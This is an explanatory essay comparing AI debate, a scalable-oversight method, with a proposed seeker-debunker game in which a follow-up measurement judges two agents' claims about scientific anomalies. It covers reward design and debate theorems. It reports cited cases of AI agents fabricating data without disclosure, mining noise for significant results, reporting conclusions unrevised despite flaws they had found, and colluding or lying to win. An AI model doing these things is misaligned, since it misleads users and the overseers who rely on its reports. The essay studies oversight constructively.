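# Anomaly-seeker and debunker games compared with AI debate

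## The two games and the problem each addresses

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, rewards the winner. The seeker-debunker game also sets two AI agents against each other, but over scientific data. The seeker earns reward by reporting observations that accepted laws do not explain, and the debunker by tracing those observations to ordinary causes. A new measurement decides between them. The literature on debate began in 2018 and includes theorems and trials. The seeker-debunker game is a design idea with no settled literature under that name, though researchers have built several of its parts, usually for other purposes.

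Some work is easy to check even when it is hard to do. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game of chess, and a programmer can run new code against its tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) gives an example that is also hard to check, in which an AI agent carries out a whole social science research project. The request is loose, the agent makes many choices that could reasonably have gone another way, and some requirements go unstated because any trained researcher knows them. For example, the agent should not compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. A paper that breaks this rule can look just like one that follows it, and even an expert would struggle to grade it from the finished text.

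In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) rank tasks by how hard they are to supervise. For the easiest tasks, a person can show the machine what to do. For harder tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person cannot demonstrate the behaviour but can recognise success. For still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to that criticism.

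Scalable oversight means methods by which a limited supervisor can check work that the supervisor could not do or fully inspect. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, treats it as a problem of feedback, namely how to train an AI system to write a better report on public policy or a scientific experiment without understanding the science. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the volume of AI work may also overwhelm human reviewers, long before the work exceeds what experts can understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. They know of no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the evidence on such protocols comes from proofs and experiments.

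### Debate as proposed in 2018

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps instructed only to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The roles are the same except for who speaks first, and one neural network can play both, much as Go programs learn by playing themselves. Neither agent has to defend an assigned falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

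Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply, without listing the beaches, weather and air fares, until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up. If both debaters are strong, Bob attacks Alaska with the best objection he can find, so an answer that survives it would probably survive the weaker objections he left out. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can count the score after two champions finish the game.

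AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a story consistent wherever the opponent may probe it, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, true in some settings and perhaps false in others. It also requires debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot expose. Where the claim holds, honesty is the best way to win, so training agents to win should make them honest. Irving and colleagues, and later theorists, have proved precise versions of this for idealised judges.

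Irving and colleagues tested a toy version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal, one per turn. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels picked at random. When the six pixels came from a debate between an honest player and a liar who had to commit to a false label in advance, it sided with the honest player for 88.9% of the pictures. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any. Irving and colleagues write that debate over hidden material works only if what the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. For example, two agents cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

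Researchers usually test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge unopposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a weaker AI model as the judge and compares how good the rewards from each arrangement are for training a stronger model.

### Why a seeker needs an opponent and an experiment

An anomaly is an observation that departs from what accepted laws and the known behaviour of the instrument predict. An AI scientist that only confirms what everybody expects is not much use, so one approach is to reward it for surprises. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) did this with a language model that received datasets but no research question. The model proposed a hypothesis, and the system asked it repeatedly whether the hypothesis was true. The system then ran an analysis,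 showed the model the result and asked again. If the model's average belief crossed even odds in either direction, the system counted a surprise and looked for more hypotheses nearby. On 21 datasets, with up to 500 hypotheses each, the method found 5% to 29% more surprises than rival search methods, and about two thirds of them surprised human experts.

A surprising result can be false, though. A coding error that flips the sign of an effect, for example, would surprise both the model and the experts. AutoDiscovery's agents criticise and repair their own work, but none is rewarded for showing that a surprise has a mundane explanation.

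Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the model, whereas a sound test chosen in advance would do so about 5% of the time. An agent can produce a finding from noise without inventing anything, by trying several analyses and reporting the one that looks best. Users sometimes push agents in the same direction. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent for analysing product experiments that, in a number of sessions, advised people who wanted positive results to drop the readings from unfavourable days.

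Some agents do make up data. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, cites tests in which seven models were given empty or insufficient data and told not to report failure. They made up data in 57.1% of runs, and in 20.6% they did not disclose it. Once the models could report a failure, undisclosed fabrication fell to 3.2%. In all these cases the pressure came from a prompt or a user. Training a seeker on a reward for anomalies would presumably create stronger pressure.

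Asking the seeker to check its own work is easy but seems to be a weak remedy. In another study that Zhou cites, covering 800 agent runs on tasks from published papers, the most common failure was that the agent found a flaw during its own review but still reported its conclusion unrevised. This happened in 82.5% of the analyses. The seeker-debunker game therefore adds a second agent with the opposite incentive. The debunker is rewarded for showing that the reported anomaly has an ordinary cause, one within known science, such as chance, a calibration error, contamination or a coding mistake.

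Adding an opponent may only produce a stalemate. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite instructions. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no connection. Using choices an epidemiologist could defend, the first agent reported a small but highly significant association (p = 0.0006) and the second found no significant association (p = 0.855). The results conflict less than the p-values suggest, because the second agent's margin of error included the first agent's estimate. But a reader of both reports would still not know what to believe, and a third analysis of the same survey would only add another opinion. Fa and Culjak conclude that further analysis tends to produce more plausible explanations, and that only new experiments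 designed to distinguish between them can narrow them down.

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present POPPER, a system whose agents design one test after another of a hypothesis and combine the results so that false positives stay below a set rate. The version they built uses existing databases. It can keep its guarantee because the agents choose each test before looking at the data it will use. Old data that nobody has looked at can therefore expose a lucky fluctuation. It is less useful for detecting a fault in the instrument, since the unexamined half of an archive may well have the same fault as the examined half. This is why a follow-up experiment, a new measurement made after the claim, is used to decide between seeker and debunker.

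### One channel in a thousand

Suppose an archive holds old readings from a detector with 1,000 channels, and an accepted law predicts what each channel should record. The seeker compares prediction and reading channel by channel and reports one channel where the readings run too high, by an amount that chance alone would produce about one time in a thousand. Because the seeker checked 1,000 channels, about one such result should turn up even if the law holds everywhere.

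The debunker could say just that, but in this story it suggests something more specific, that the detector's electronics read high when they warm up and that the temperature drifted while the data came in. The archive has no temperature record good enough to settle the matter, so the laboratory measures the same channel again while holding the temperature steady. If the excess is still there, the seeker collects its reward; otherwise the debunker does.

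The repeat tests for chance as well as for drift. The laboratory looks at only one channel, named beforehand, so chance has only about a one-in-a-thousand probability of producing an excess as large as the original. The laboratory also knows from the debunker's objection which condition to control. An excess that survives could still have another ordinary cause, which is one reason the comparison with debate needs care.

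Parts of this story exist in working systems. *The Robots are Coming* (2026) describes early experiments by Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for radio signals from other civilisations. Its AI models do a debunker's job by rejecting candidate signals that appear both when the telescope points at the target and when it points away, a sign of interference. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), an agent commits to a numerical prediction before each real experiment, although the same agent then judges whether the result supports it. The agents in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) take measurements on a diamond-based quantum device and can reject one another's work, within operating limits that people set. In Zhou's pipeline, two analyst agents built on models from different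 companies debate their readings of archived X-ray data. None of these systems rewards one agent for finding anomalies and another for explaining them away, with a new measurement to decide which agent gets the reward.

| | Debate | Seeker and debunker |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Two debaters with mirror-image roles | One agent reports anomalies, the other explains them away |
| What each side must show | That its answer stands up better than the opponent's | Seeker: the anomaly survives a new test. Debunker: an ordinary cause accounts for it |
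| Who judges | A person or a weaker AI model | The result of a follow-up experiment |
| What a verdict costs | The judge's time and attention | Instrument time, materials and waiting |
| Whether new information enters | Only facts the debaters already hold | Yes, a result that neither agent had |

Human verdicts and detector measurements differ in how easily a model can replace them, as well as in the resources they require. Irving and colleagues expect a model trained on human verdicts to judge most debates, so that people need to judge only some of them. A model trained on past measurements is a poor substitute for the detector when the dispute is over whether past regularities have failed.

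A fact can be new to the judge of a debate even if both debaters knew it from the start, as with the pixels of the hidden digit. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, suspect that this is the usual situation, because an AI system's advantage over people may lie less in computing power than in facts it has learned about the world. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, present a mathematical model in which the judge performs one experiment after the arguments end, and the debaters' payoffs depend on the result. In the basic version, the debaters know the true state of the world before they argue, so the experiment can surprise only the judge, whereas the seeker and the debunker both have yet to learn about the channel.

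*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets the judge consult an oracle, an outside source of answers that the parties cannot compute themselves. The oracle mainly represents human judgement, but it can also include camera or sensor readings. In principle, the detector at controlled temperature could therefore replace the human rater. In practice, AI systems have read an enormous amount of human writing and can often guess what a person will say, but they have far less to go on when predicting a measurement that nobody has made yet. Which of debate's guarantees depend on the judge being a person, and which depend only on having a reliable source of answers?

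## Roles and rewards of the seeker and the debunker

A game's guarantees depend on how it rewards its players. Debate is zero-sum, so one agent's reward determines the other's. The seeker and debunker do different jobs, so their rewards need more careful design. No published system seems to have used a full set of payoffs for this game, so the formulas below are a proposal that combines parts researchers have tested elsewhere.

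### One round

In the earlier example of the detector with 1,000 channels, the seeker moves first, by filing a claim or staying silent. A claim must be specific enough for a test to refute it, such as that channel 412 reads too high and that a week-long repeat measurement will show an excess above a certain threshold. The debunker reads the claim, the archive and the instrument's logs. It then proposes an ordinary cause, here a drift in temperature, and gives its probability q that the excess will survive when the laboratory controls for that cause. The laboratory holds the temperature steady and measures channel 412 for a week. The outcome y is 1 if the excess is above the threshold and 0 if it is not.

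The payments depend only on the claim, q and y, so nobody has to judge which agent argued better. The line has to be in place before the measurement starts, because if the laboratory drew it afterwards, the agents would argue over where it belonged and somebody would have to judge that argument.

Until recently the debunker's job would have been the slow part of the game, because a serious attempt to refute a result takes a scientist a long time. Fa and Culjak think AI agents change this, citing expert comparisons in which POPPER did about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians at testing hypotheses, in a fraction of the time.

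### Where simple rewards fail

The most obvious payment copies debate and gives one point to whichever agent the measurement favours:

$$R_{\text{seeker}} = y, \qquad R_{\text{debunker}} = 1 - y$$

The seeker then loses nothing by filing a claim with a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving, so it may as well file one for every channel. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds the same fault in the tests that developers use to compare language models. If a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model does best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey score answers this way.

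The debunker's reward works better than the seeker's, though not well. If drift caused the excess, the debunker has to name drift to win, because otherwise the laboratory will not control for it and the excess will persist. But if the excess was a fluke, the debunker wins with any objection. The debunker also never gains by admitting that a claim looks sound, so the laboratory learns nothing from the debunker about which claims deserve instrument time.

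A debunker rewarded for accuracy can score well without reading the claims. Suppose it calls each claim "genuine" or "ordinary" and earns a point when the follow-up agrees. Suppose also that 1 claim in 100 is genuine and, for simplicity, that genuine anomalies always survive the follow-up and the others never do. A debunker that calls every claim "ordinary" is right 99% of the time.

Investigating claims would lower the debunker's score. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are genuine anomalies, and the debunker has a check that flags 90% of the genuine ones and 5% of the rest. The check flags 90 genuine anomalies and 495 ordinary claims. If the debunker endorses only the flagged claims, its verdicts are right 95% of the time, whereas calling every claim ordinary would be right 99% of the time. The check is still valuable, because about 15% of the flagged claims are genuine, compared with 1% overall.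 But a yes-or-no verdict can't express that difference. Since a flagged claim is still probably ordinary, training on this reward would teach the debunker to ignore its own evidence.

### Odds for the seeker

The seeker's problem has a simple repair, which is to charge for failure. Let the seeker gain 10 points when a claim survives, lose 1 when it fails, and get nothing for silence. If the seeker thinks a claim will survive with probability p, filing it earns on average

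$$10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1$$

The expected score is positive only when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A claim with a 1% chance now loses 0.89 points on average, so the seeker does not report it. With a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold is L/(G + L), and the laboratory can set it at any level by choosing G and L. A gain-to-loss ratio of 10 to 1 suits a laboratory that will run up to eleven follow-ups for each claim that survives.

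*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes the same arithmetic for tests of language models. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" earns nothing. With t = 1/11, the penalty is 1/10, which matches the seeker's odds. The paper also recommends stating the threshold in the instructions. A model given the threshold can use the same policy at every setting, because answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold is always best. So in a month when the detector is busy, the laboratory could in principle raise the threshold without retraining the seeker.

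This depends on the seeker having a sensible p. If it picked channel 412 because that channel was the most striking of 1,000, it will be far too confident unless it accounts for how many channels it searched. The penalty at least gives it a reason to learn to do so.

### A scored probability for the debunker

The fix for the debunker is to drop the yes-or-no verdict and score q with a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. A standard example is the Brier score, which penalizes the debunker by (q − y)², the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

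To see why honesty pays, let p now be the debunker's real belief that the excess will survive. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q². The average is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not contain q, so the debunker cannot reduce it by changing its forecast. The first term is zero when q = p and positive everywhere else. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, rather than its square, its average would be p + q(1 − 2p). For any p below one half, that is smallest at q = 0, so the debunker would again do best by dismissing everything.

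*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a derivation that links this score to the seeker's odds. The laboratory could pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and offer a bet at that threshold, which a program accepts whenever the debunker's stated q is higher. Averaged over all thresholds, the payoff equals the Brier score plus a term that q does not affect. The debunker is therefore in effect betting at every threshold, while the seeker bets at only one. If the debunker states too low a q, it misses bets it would have wanted, and if it states too high a q, it accepts bets it would have refused.

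Here is how the policies compare on the 10,000 claims:

| Debunker's policy | Verdicts that match the follow-up | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every claim (q = 0) | 99% | 0.0100 |
| State 1% for every claim | 99% | 0.0099 |
| Run the check and act on it (q about 15% for flagged claims, 0.1% for the rest) | 95% | 0.0086 |

Looking at the evidence now scores better than dismissing every claim, but only by 0.0014 points per claim, which is a small reward for investigating. The seeker's odds increase this margin by keeping most hopeless claims out of the game. If 3 in 10 of the filed claims are genuine, dismissing everything brings a penalty of 0.30 points per claim, and the same check reduces it to 0.06.

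There is still a hole in the scheme. Suppose the debunker knows that drift caused the excess. It can name drift and state a q near 0. Or it can blame something irrelevant, let the excess survive, and state a q near 1. Its forecast is excellent either way, so the Brier score alone gives it no reason to explain anything. It needs to earn something for making the excess go away:

$$R_{\text{debunker}} = (1-y) - (q-y)^2$$

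Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers this combination in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which studies language models that answer a question and state their confidence. A model's reward is one point if its answer is correct and zero otherwise, minus the Brier penalty. The theorem shows that a model earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its honest confidence in it. The debunker's reward has the same formula, with "a cause that removes the excess" in place of "a correct answer". If the cause it names has probability u of removing the excess, an honest debunker earns u − u(1 − u) = u² on average, so it should look for the cause with the largest u.

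The logarithmic score is also proper, but it would not work here. Its penalties have no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues show that adding it to a reward for correctness can backfire. A debunker whose best explanation has a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points. If it was sure the excess was not a fluke, it would do better to name a cause it knew was irrelevant and predict with certainty that the excess would survive, which earns 0.

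Damani and colleagues tested whether the Brier term produces honest probabilities in practice. They trained a small language model with and without it on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed some of the needed paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points without the term and 3 points with it. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% without the term and 62.1% with it). But on six kinds of question that the model had not trained on, the term only narrowed the gap from 46 points to 21. This last result is more relevant to a debunker, because an anomaly is by definition unlike most of what came before it.

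### How the payoffs differ from debate's

In debate, one agent receives a reward of *a* and the other receives −*a*. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge could set *a* to any value between −1 and 1, because an agent that is losing a simple win-or-lose game has an incentive to risk a misleading argument. They warn against rewarding both agents for honesty. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so two agents could both be rewarded for telling lies that are consistent with each other.

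The repaired payoffs are not zero-sum, since a surviving claim earns the seeker 10 points while the debunker forgoes about 1. The experiment limits what the two can gain by colluding, because they cannot make a working detector read high by agreement. But they could agree to leave a cause unnamed. If both know about the drift and the debunker blames something else, the seeker gets 10 points, and their combined score is 10 points higher than if the debunker had exposed the drift.

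In a single round, the debunker has no reason to give up its point. Over many rounds, it might do so if the seeker found a way to reciprocate, or if developers trained one network on the sum of both rewards. Repetition is less of a risk in debate because, as Irving and colleagues note, an agent's memory of earlier debates does not change its best play in a zero-sum game.

The laboratory can easily restore most of the opposition by setting the debunker's reward to the negative of the seeker's reward and then subtracting the Brier penalty. The two rewards then add up to −(q − y)², which is never above zero, so the pair can't gain by letting a bad claim through. The debunker's best q and best choice of cause stay the same.

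The seeker and debunker have unequal roles, while the two debaters in the 2018 version of AI debate have mirror-image roles. Two later debate protocols also have unequal roles, though both are still zero-sum. In doubly-efficient debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one model produces an answer, which stands unless the other points out a flaw. The roles differ more in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), where a prover makes claims, an estimator gives them probabilities, and the prover bets on whether each probability is too high or too low. The estimator's job is close to the debunker's.

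Other training games have dropped the zero-sum rule. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) pits a generator, which tries to slip errors into a chain of reasoning, against a checker. The checker gains 1 for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. The generator gains 1 for an error that passes, gets nothing for one that the checker catches, and loses 1 for writing a correct step. On their own, these payoffs allow a stalemate similar to the one in which the debunker always dismisses. If the generator corrupts every step and the checker rejects every step, neither can gain by changing its behaviour.

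### The nearest working systems

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a conjecturing agent and a skeptical agent that play against each other using data on surfaces made of triangles, some shaped like spheres and others like doughnuts. The conjecturing agent steers a program that fits formulas to these data. A translator turns each resulting statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and an automated prover tries to prove it.

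The skeptical agent controls how much weight each surface has in the data the conjecturing agent sees, and it never argues. It can give weight to a doughnut, for example, to break a pattern that holds only for spheres. The game ends when the prover proves a statement that passes some checks against triviality, or after fifty attempts. A proof gives the conjecturing agent its largest reward and the skeptical agent an equal penalty. The conjecturing agent also gets small rewards for longer statements, so the game is competitive but not zero-sum, as Aggarwal and colleagues point out.

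They tested whether the system could rediscover an old idea from topology. On any surface shaped like a sphere, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2, and on a doughnut it is 0. Mathematicians eventually explained the difference with a second quantity, which counts holes by means of algebra. The system started with neither quantity and had to find both and connect them. On spheres and doughnuts, only the full system managed it. The researchers then removed parts one at a time and measured how many of the proved statements used either quantity:

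| Version | Share of proved statements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 12.72% | 9.83–16.83% |
| Random noise added to the proof score | 7.84% | 1.85–16.22% |
| No reward for a proof | 7.02% | 5.23–8.86% |
| No skeptical agent | 5.90% | 3.52–8.87% |
| Formula-fitting program alone | 0% | – |

Removing the skeptical agent cut the share by more than half but hardly changed how often the system produced corners minus edges plus faces (2.47% of all statements with the skeptical agent, 2.39% without). Aggarwal and colleagues see the skeptical agent as keeping an early, trivial statement from ending the game too soon. That is useful but quite different from debunking. The skeptical agent names no cause and states no probability. Its judge is a theorem prover, and instrument problems such as detector drift do not affect a correct proof.

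Rewarding a debunker for making claims fail tempts it to ask for a follow-up so insensitive that no excess could show up. *Let the Abyss Stare Back* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes DASES, a system that forbids this kind of move by letting its falsifier make the test harder but not change the task. The system looks for a better loss function, the formula that measures a classifier's errors while it learns. One agent proposes a formula and may alter nothing else. The classifier then learns to name the shape in a picture. In the training pictures, each kind of shape usually appears on its own kind of background, so a classifier can do well by recognising backgrounds alone.

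The falsifier studies each candidate and generates new pictures to make it fail. It may swap the backgrounds, thin the outlines or push a shape to the edge of the picture, as long as the shape still determines the answer and a person could still recognise it. A third agent works out why the candidate failed and suggests the smallest correction. A candidate survives if every type of error stays below a limit the researchers set in advance. DASES uses this rule instead of payoffs.

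The standard loss function scored 94.2% on ordinary held-out pictures, 43.8% on the falsifier's tests, and 31.6% after the falsifier added a harder batch. The winning formula scored 54.4% on a still harder set, and the last attack lowered its score by only 0.1 points. These figures need caution because their caption labels the sequence "predicted" and the manuscript still has placeholders where table numbers should be. On standard image collections, the winning formula beat the standard loss function in all 13 comparisons, by less than one percentage point in 12 of them.

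DASES tests each claim after it is made, as the full game would. But its falsifier generates the test data by running code, so a claim can fail only in ways that the code can produce. The falsifier also gets no reward for a correct diagnosis and makes no forecasts that could be scored.

Two systems that work with text follow the order of play more closely. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names one requirement that a model's output probably violates, an external validator checks that requirement, and both models learn from the result. The validator settles a specific objection by examining the output, without making a new observation of nature. *FALCA* (2026) trains agents that search documents for answers. A searcher proposes candidate answers, and a separate falsifier looks for counterevidence before returning "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", along with suggestions for what to look up next.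 Its evidence comes from existing documents, so it cannot settle a dispute that requires a new measurement.

AutoDiscovery comes closest to the seeker, and its reward fills a gap in the payoffs above. Ten points for every survivor would reward the seeker even for reporting a well-known quirk of the detector. Agarwal and colleagues instead reward surprise, measured by the shift in the model's belief. If the model agrees with a hypothesis k times out of n before the analysis, its belief is (1 + k)/(2 + n). If it agrees k′ times out of n afterwards, its belief becomes (1 + k + k′)/(2 + 2n). For example, if the model agrees 8 times out of 10 before the analysis and once out of 10 afterwards, its belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45, which counts as a surprise. With 4 agreements afterwards, the belief would be 0.59 and the search would receive no reward.

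When the search followed the model's direct answers about whether a hypothesis was surprising, instead of this calculation, the share of its findings that also surprised people fell from about two thirds to 11%. Annotators checked 175 of the analyses on one dataset and found that 98% of the programs carried out the intended test, so coding mistakes probably explain few of the surprises there. Faults in the data could explain more, and the system has no debunker or laboratory to expose them.

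AutoDiscovery uses its reward to guide a search, without training the model on it. A seeker that did train on it could earn more by professing belief in hypotheses that it expected to fail. Basing the reward on the debunker's q would be safer. If the seeker received 10(1 − q) points for each survivor, a quirk that everybody knew about would earn it almost nothing. But if the laboratory also gave the debunker the opposite of the seeker's reward, the forecasts would become unreliable. The debunker could then lower the seeker's reward by overstating q, and it would do best by stating six times its real probability, up to the limit of 1.

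## What debate theorems guarantee when the judge consults an outside source

Good payoffs achieve little if a skilled liar can still beat an honest agent. Debate theorems describe games in which the honest side has a winning strategy whatever the other side does, and they give the amount of work that strategy takes. The debaters are provers, which are powerful but untrusted, and the judge is a verifier with limited time. None of the theorems is about seekers or debunkers, so the applications to anomalies below are inferences from them, not published results.

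### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues proved the first of these theorems in 2018. Their verifier runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If two debaters with unlimited computing power help it, the verifier can settle every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end within a set number of moves.

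The class is large because it puts no limit on computing time. A computer with 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ different states, or about 10³⁰, before it has to repeat one, and nobody could read a record of that length. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches how a debate can avoid the need to read it. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains at the halfway point. If her claim is false, she is wrong about at least one half of the computation, and Bob points to that half. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of the disputed half, and the process repeats. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the verifier can check.

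The verifier does very little here, but an honest Alice and an honest Bob must both know what the memory contains after 2⁹⁹ steps. If neither can work it out, a dishonest Alice can invent a midpoint and Bob won't know which half to attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from this objection in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. Li and colleagues make the same point about arguments in general: finding out which of Alice's sub-claims is false may be much harder for Bob than writing them was for Alice. The 2018 theorem is therefore a result about ideal debaters, which trained AI systems are not.

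The debate theorem still holds when the computation can put questions to an oracle, an outside source of answers, and this matters for experiments. A 1992 theorem states that a single prover, without Bob, can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that this single-prover theorem fails once the computation includes an oracle. The single-prover method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody can supply one for human judgement or for a detector.

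### Checking a single step

Doubly-efficient debate covers only part of PSPACE, but its honest debaters could exist in practice because they run in polynomial time. The verifier does far less work than they do.

A machine M is a set of instructions, such as a computer program or a research plan in plain English. An oracle O answers a question with one bit, yes or no. The transcript records everything M writes over its T steps, including the oracle's replies, and its last entry is the answer. Each entry depends on a limited number of earlier ones, so a person can check it without reading the rest.

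Brown-Cohen and colleagues define success by two numbers. A protocol has completeness c if an honest Alice gets the verifier to accept any true claim with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. It has soundness s if an honest Bob keeps the probability of accepting any false claim at or below s, whatever Alice does. They require c to be above one half and s below it. The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power.

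If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is very simple:

1. Alice writes out the whole transcript.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, together with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The verifier reads those entries and redoes that one step, asking the oracle if the step calls for it. Alice wins if her entry was right, and Bob wins if it was wrong.

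When the claim is true, an honest Alice writes the correct transcript, and any entry Bob names will pass. When the claim is false, the correct transcript ends in "no" but Alice's ends in "yes", so hers contains a wrong entry, which Bob can find by running M himself. The honest side therefore always wins (c = 1 and s = 0). Each honest prover does roughly as much work as running M once. The number of oracle questions does not depend on the transcript's length, and the verifier's own work grows only with the length of one question and the logarithm of T.

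The paper classifies this as debate with cross-examination. The verifier may read selected parts of the transcript, and everyone may question separate copies of a debater, which cannot communicate with each other. For a language model, deleting the earlier messages from its context can be enough to make a separate copy. Copies that cannot see each other's answers will have trouble keeping a lie consistent. For debate without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker theorem, in which the verifier's work also grows with the memory that M uses.

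Suppose the seeker's case for an excess in channel 412 runs to a million steps, from the raw readings through calibration to the final number. A few thousand of those steps require consulting an outside source, such as a reference lamp or an expert's opinion on whether a stretch of data is clean. The laboratory could never audit every step, but if the debunker can rerun the analysis and name one bad step, the laboratory has to check only that one.

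This guarantee is strong and takes very little work to get, but it requires an honest seeker to make no errors at all. Any wrong entry loses the debate, even one that doesn't affect the conclusion. A seeker that gets one step in a million wrong will have at least one error in a million-step transcript about 63% of the time, and the debunker could then defeat a true claim by pointing to a harmless slip. The theorem also covers only reasoning that fits in a transcript of manageable length, which a person could in principle check by reading it all.

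### When the source is noisy

Detectors and people don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one surprising reply proves nothing and the simple protocol fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give a second protocol for an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. They intend it for human judgement and for "other types of responses from nature", such as real-world data and observations.

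In this version, Alice states probabilities and the two debaters build the transcript together, one entry at a time. In each round:

1. Alice states p̂, the probability that the next entry is 1 given the entries so far.
2. The two sides each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the result is at most p̂, the next entry is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
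3. Bob either lets the debate continue or aborts it. If he aborts, the verifier puts the same question to the oracle many times and compares the share of 1s with p̂. Alice wins if they nearly agree, and Bob wins if they don't.

If Bob never aborts, the last entry is the verdict.

Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75 that the next entry is 1, and the debaters' random numbers are 0.62 and 0.90. The numbers add up to 1.52, and the fractional part, 0.52, is below 0.75, so the next entry is 1. Without this joint draw, Alice could state honest probabilities throughout and then report only the outcomes that suited her, and no check of her probabilities would expose that. The numbers come from separate copies of the debaters, so neither side can adjust its number to the other's, and the fractional part of the sum is uniformly random as long as one side is honest.

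Bob also takes a risk by aborting, because he loses the whole debate if Alice's probability was right. In the paper's example, Alice leaves a study out of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in that study. Bob aborts, and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw, even though the rest disagree with her.

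There is a subtler way to cheat. Alice could shade every probability by an amount too small for the verifier to detect, and over T steps the shading could add up to a different answer. To exclude this, the theorem requires M to be K-Lipschitz, which is a form of stability. If O′ is any other oracle, then

$$\left|P(M^{O}=1)-P(M^{O'}=1)\right| < K\,\max_z\left|P(O(z)=1)-P(O'(z)=1)\right|$$

If no answer's probability changes by more than a small amount, the probability of the final "yes" changes by less than K times that amount.

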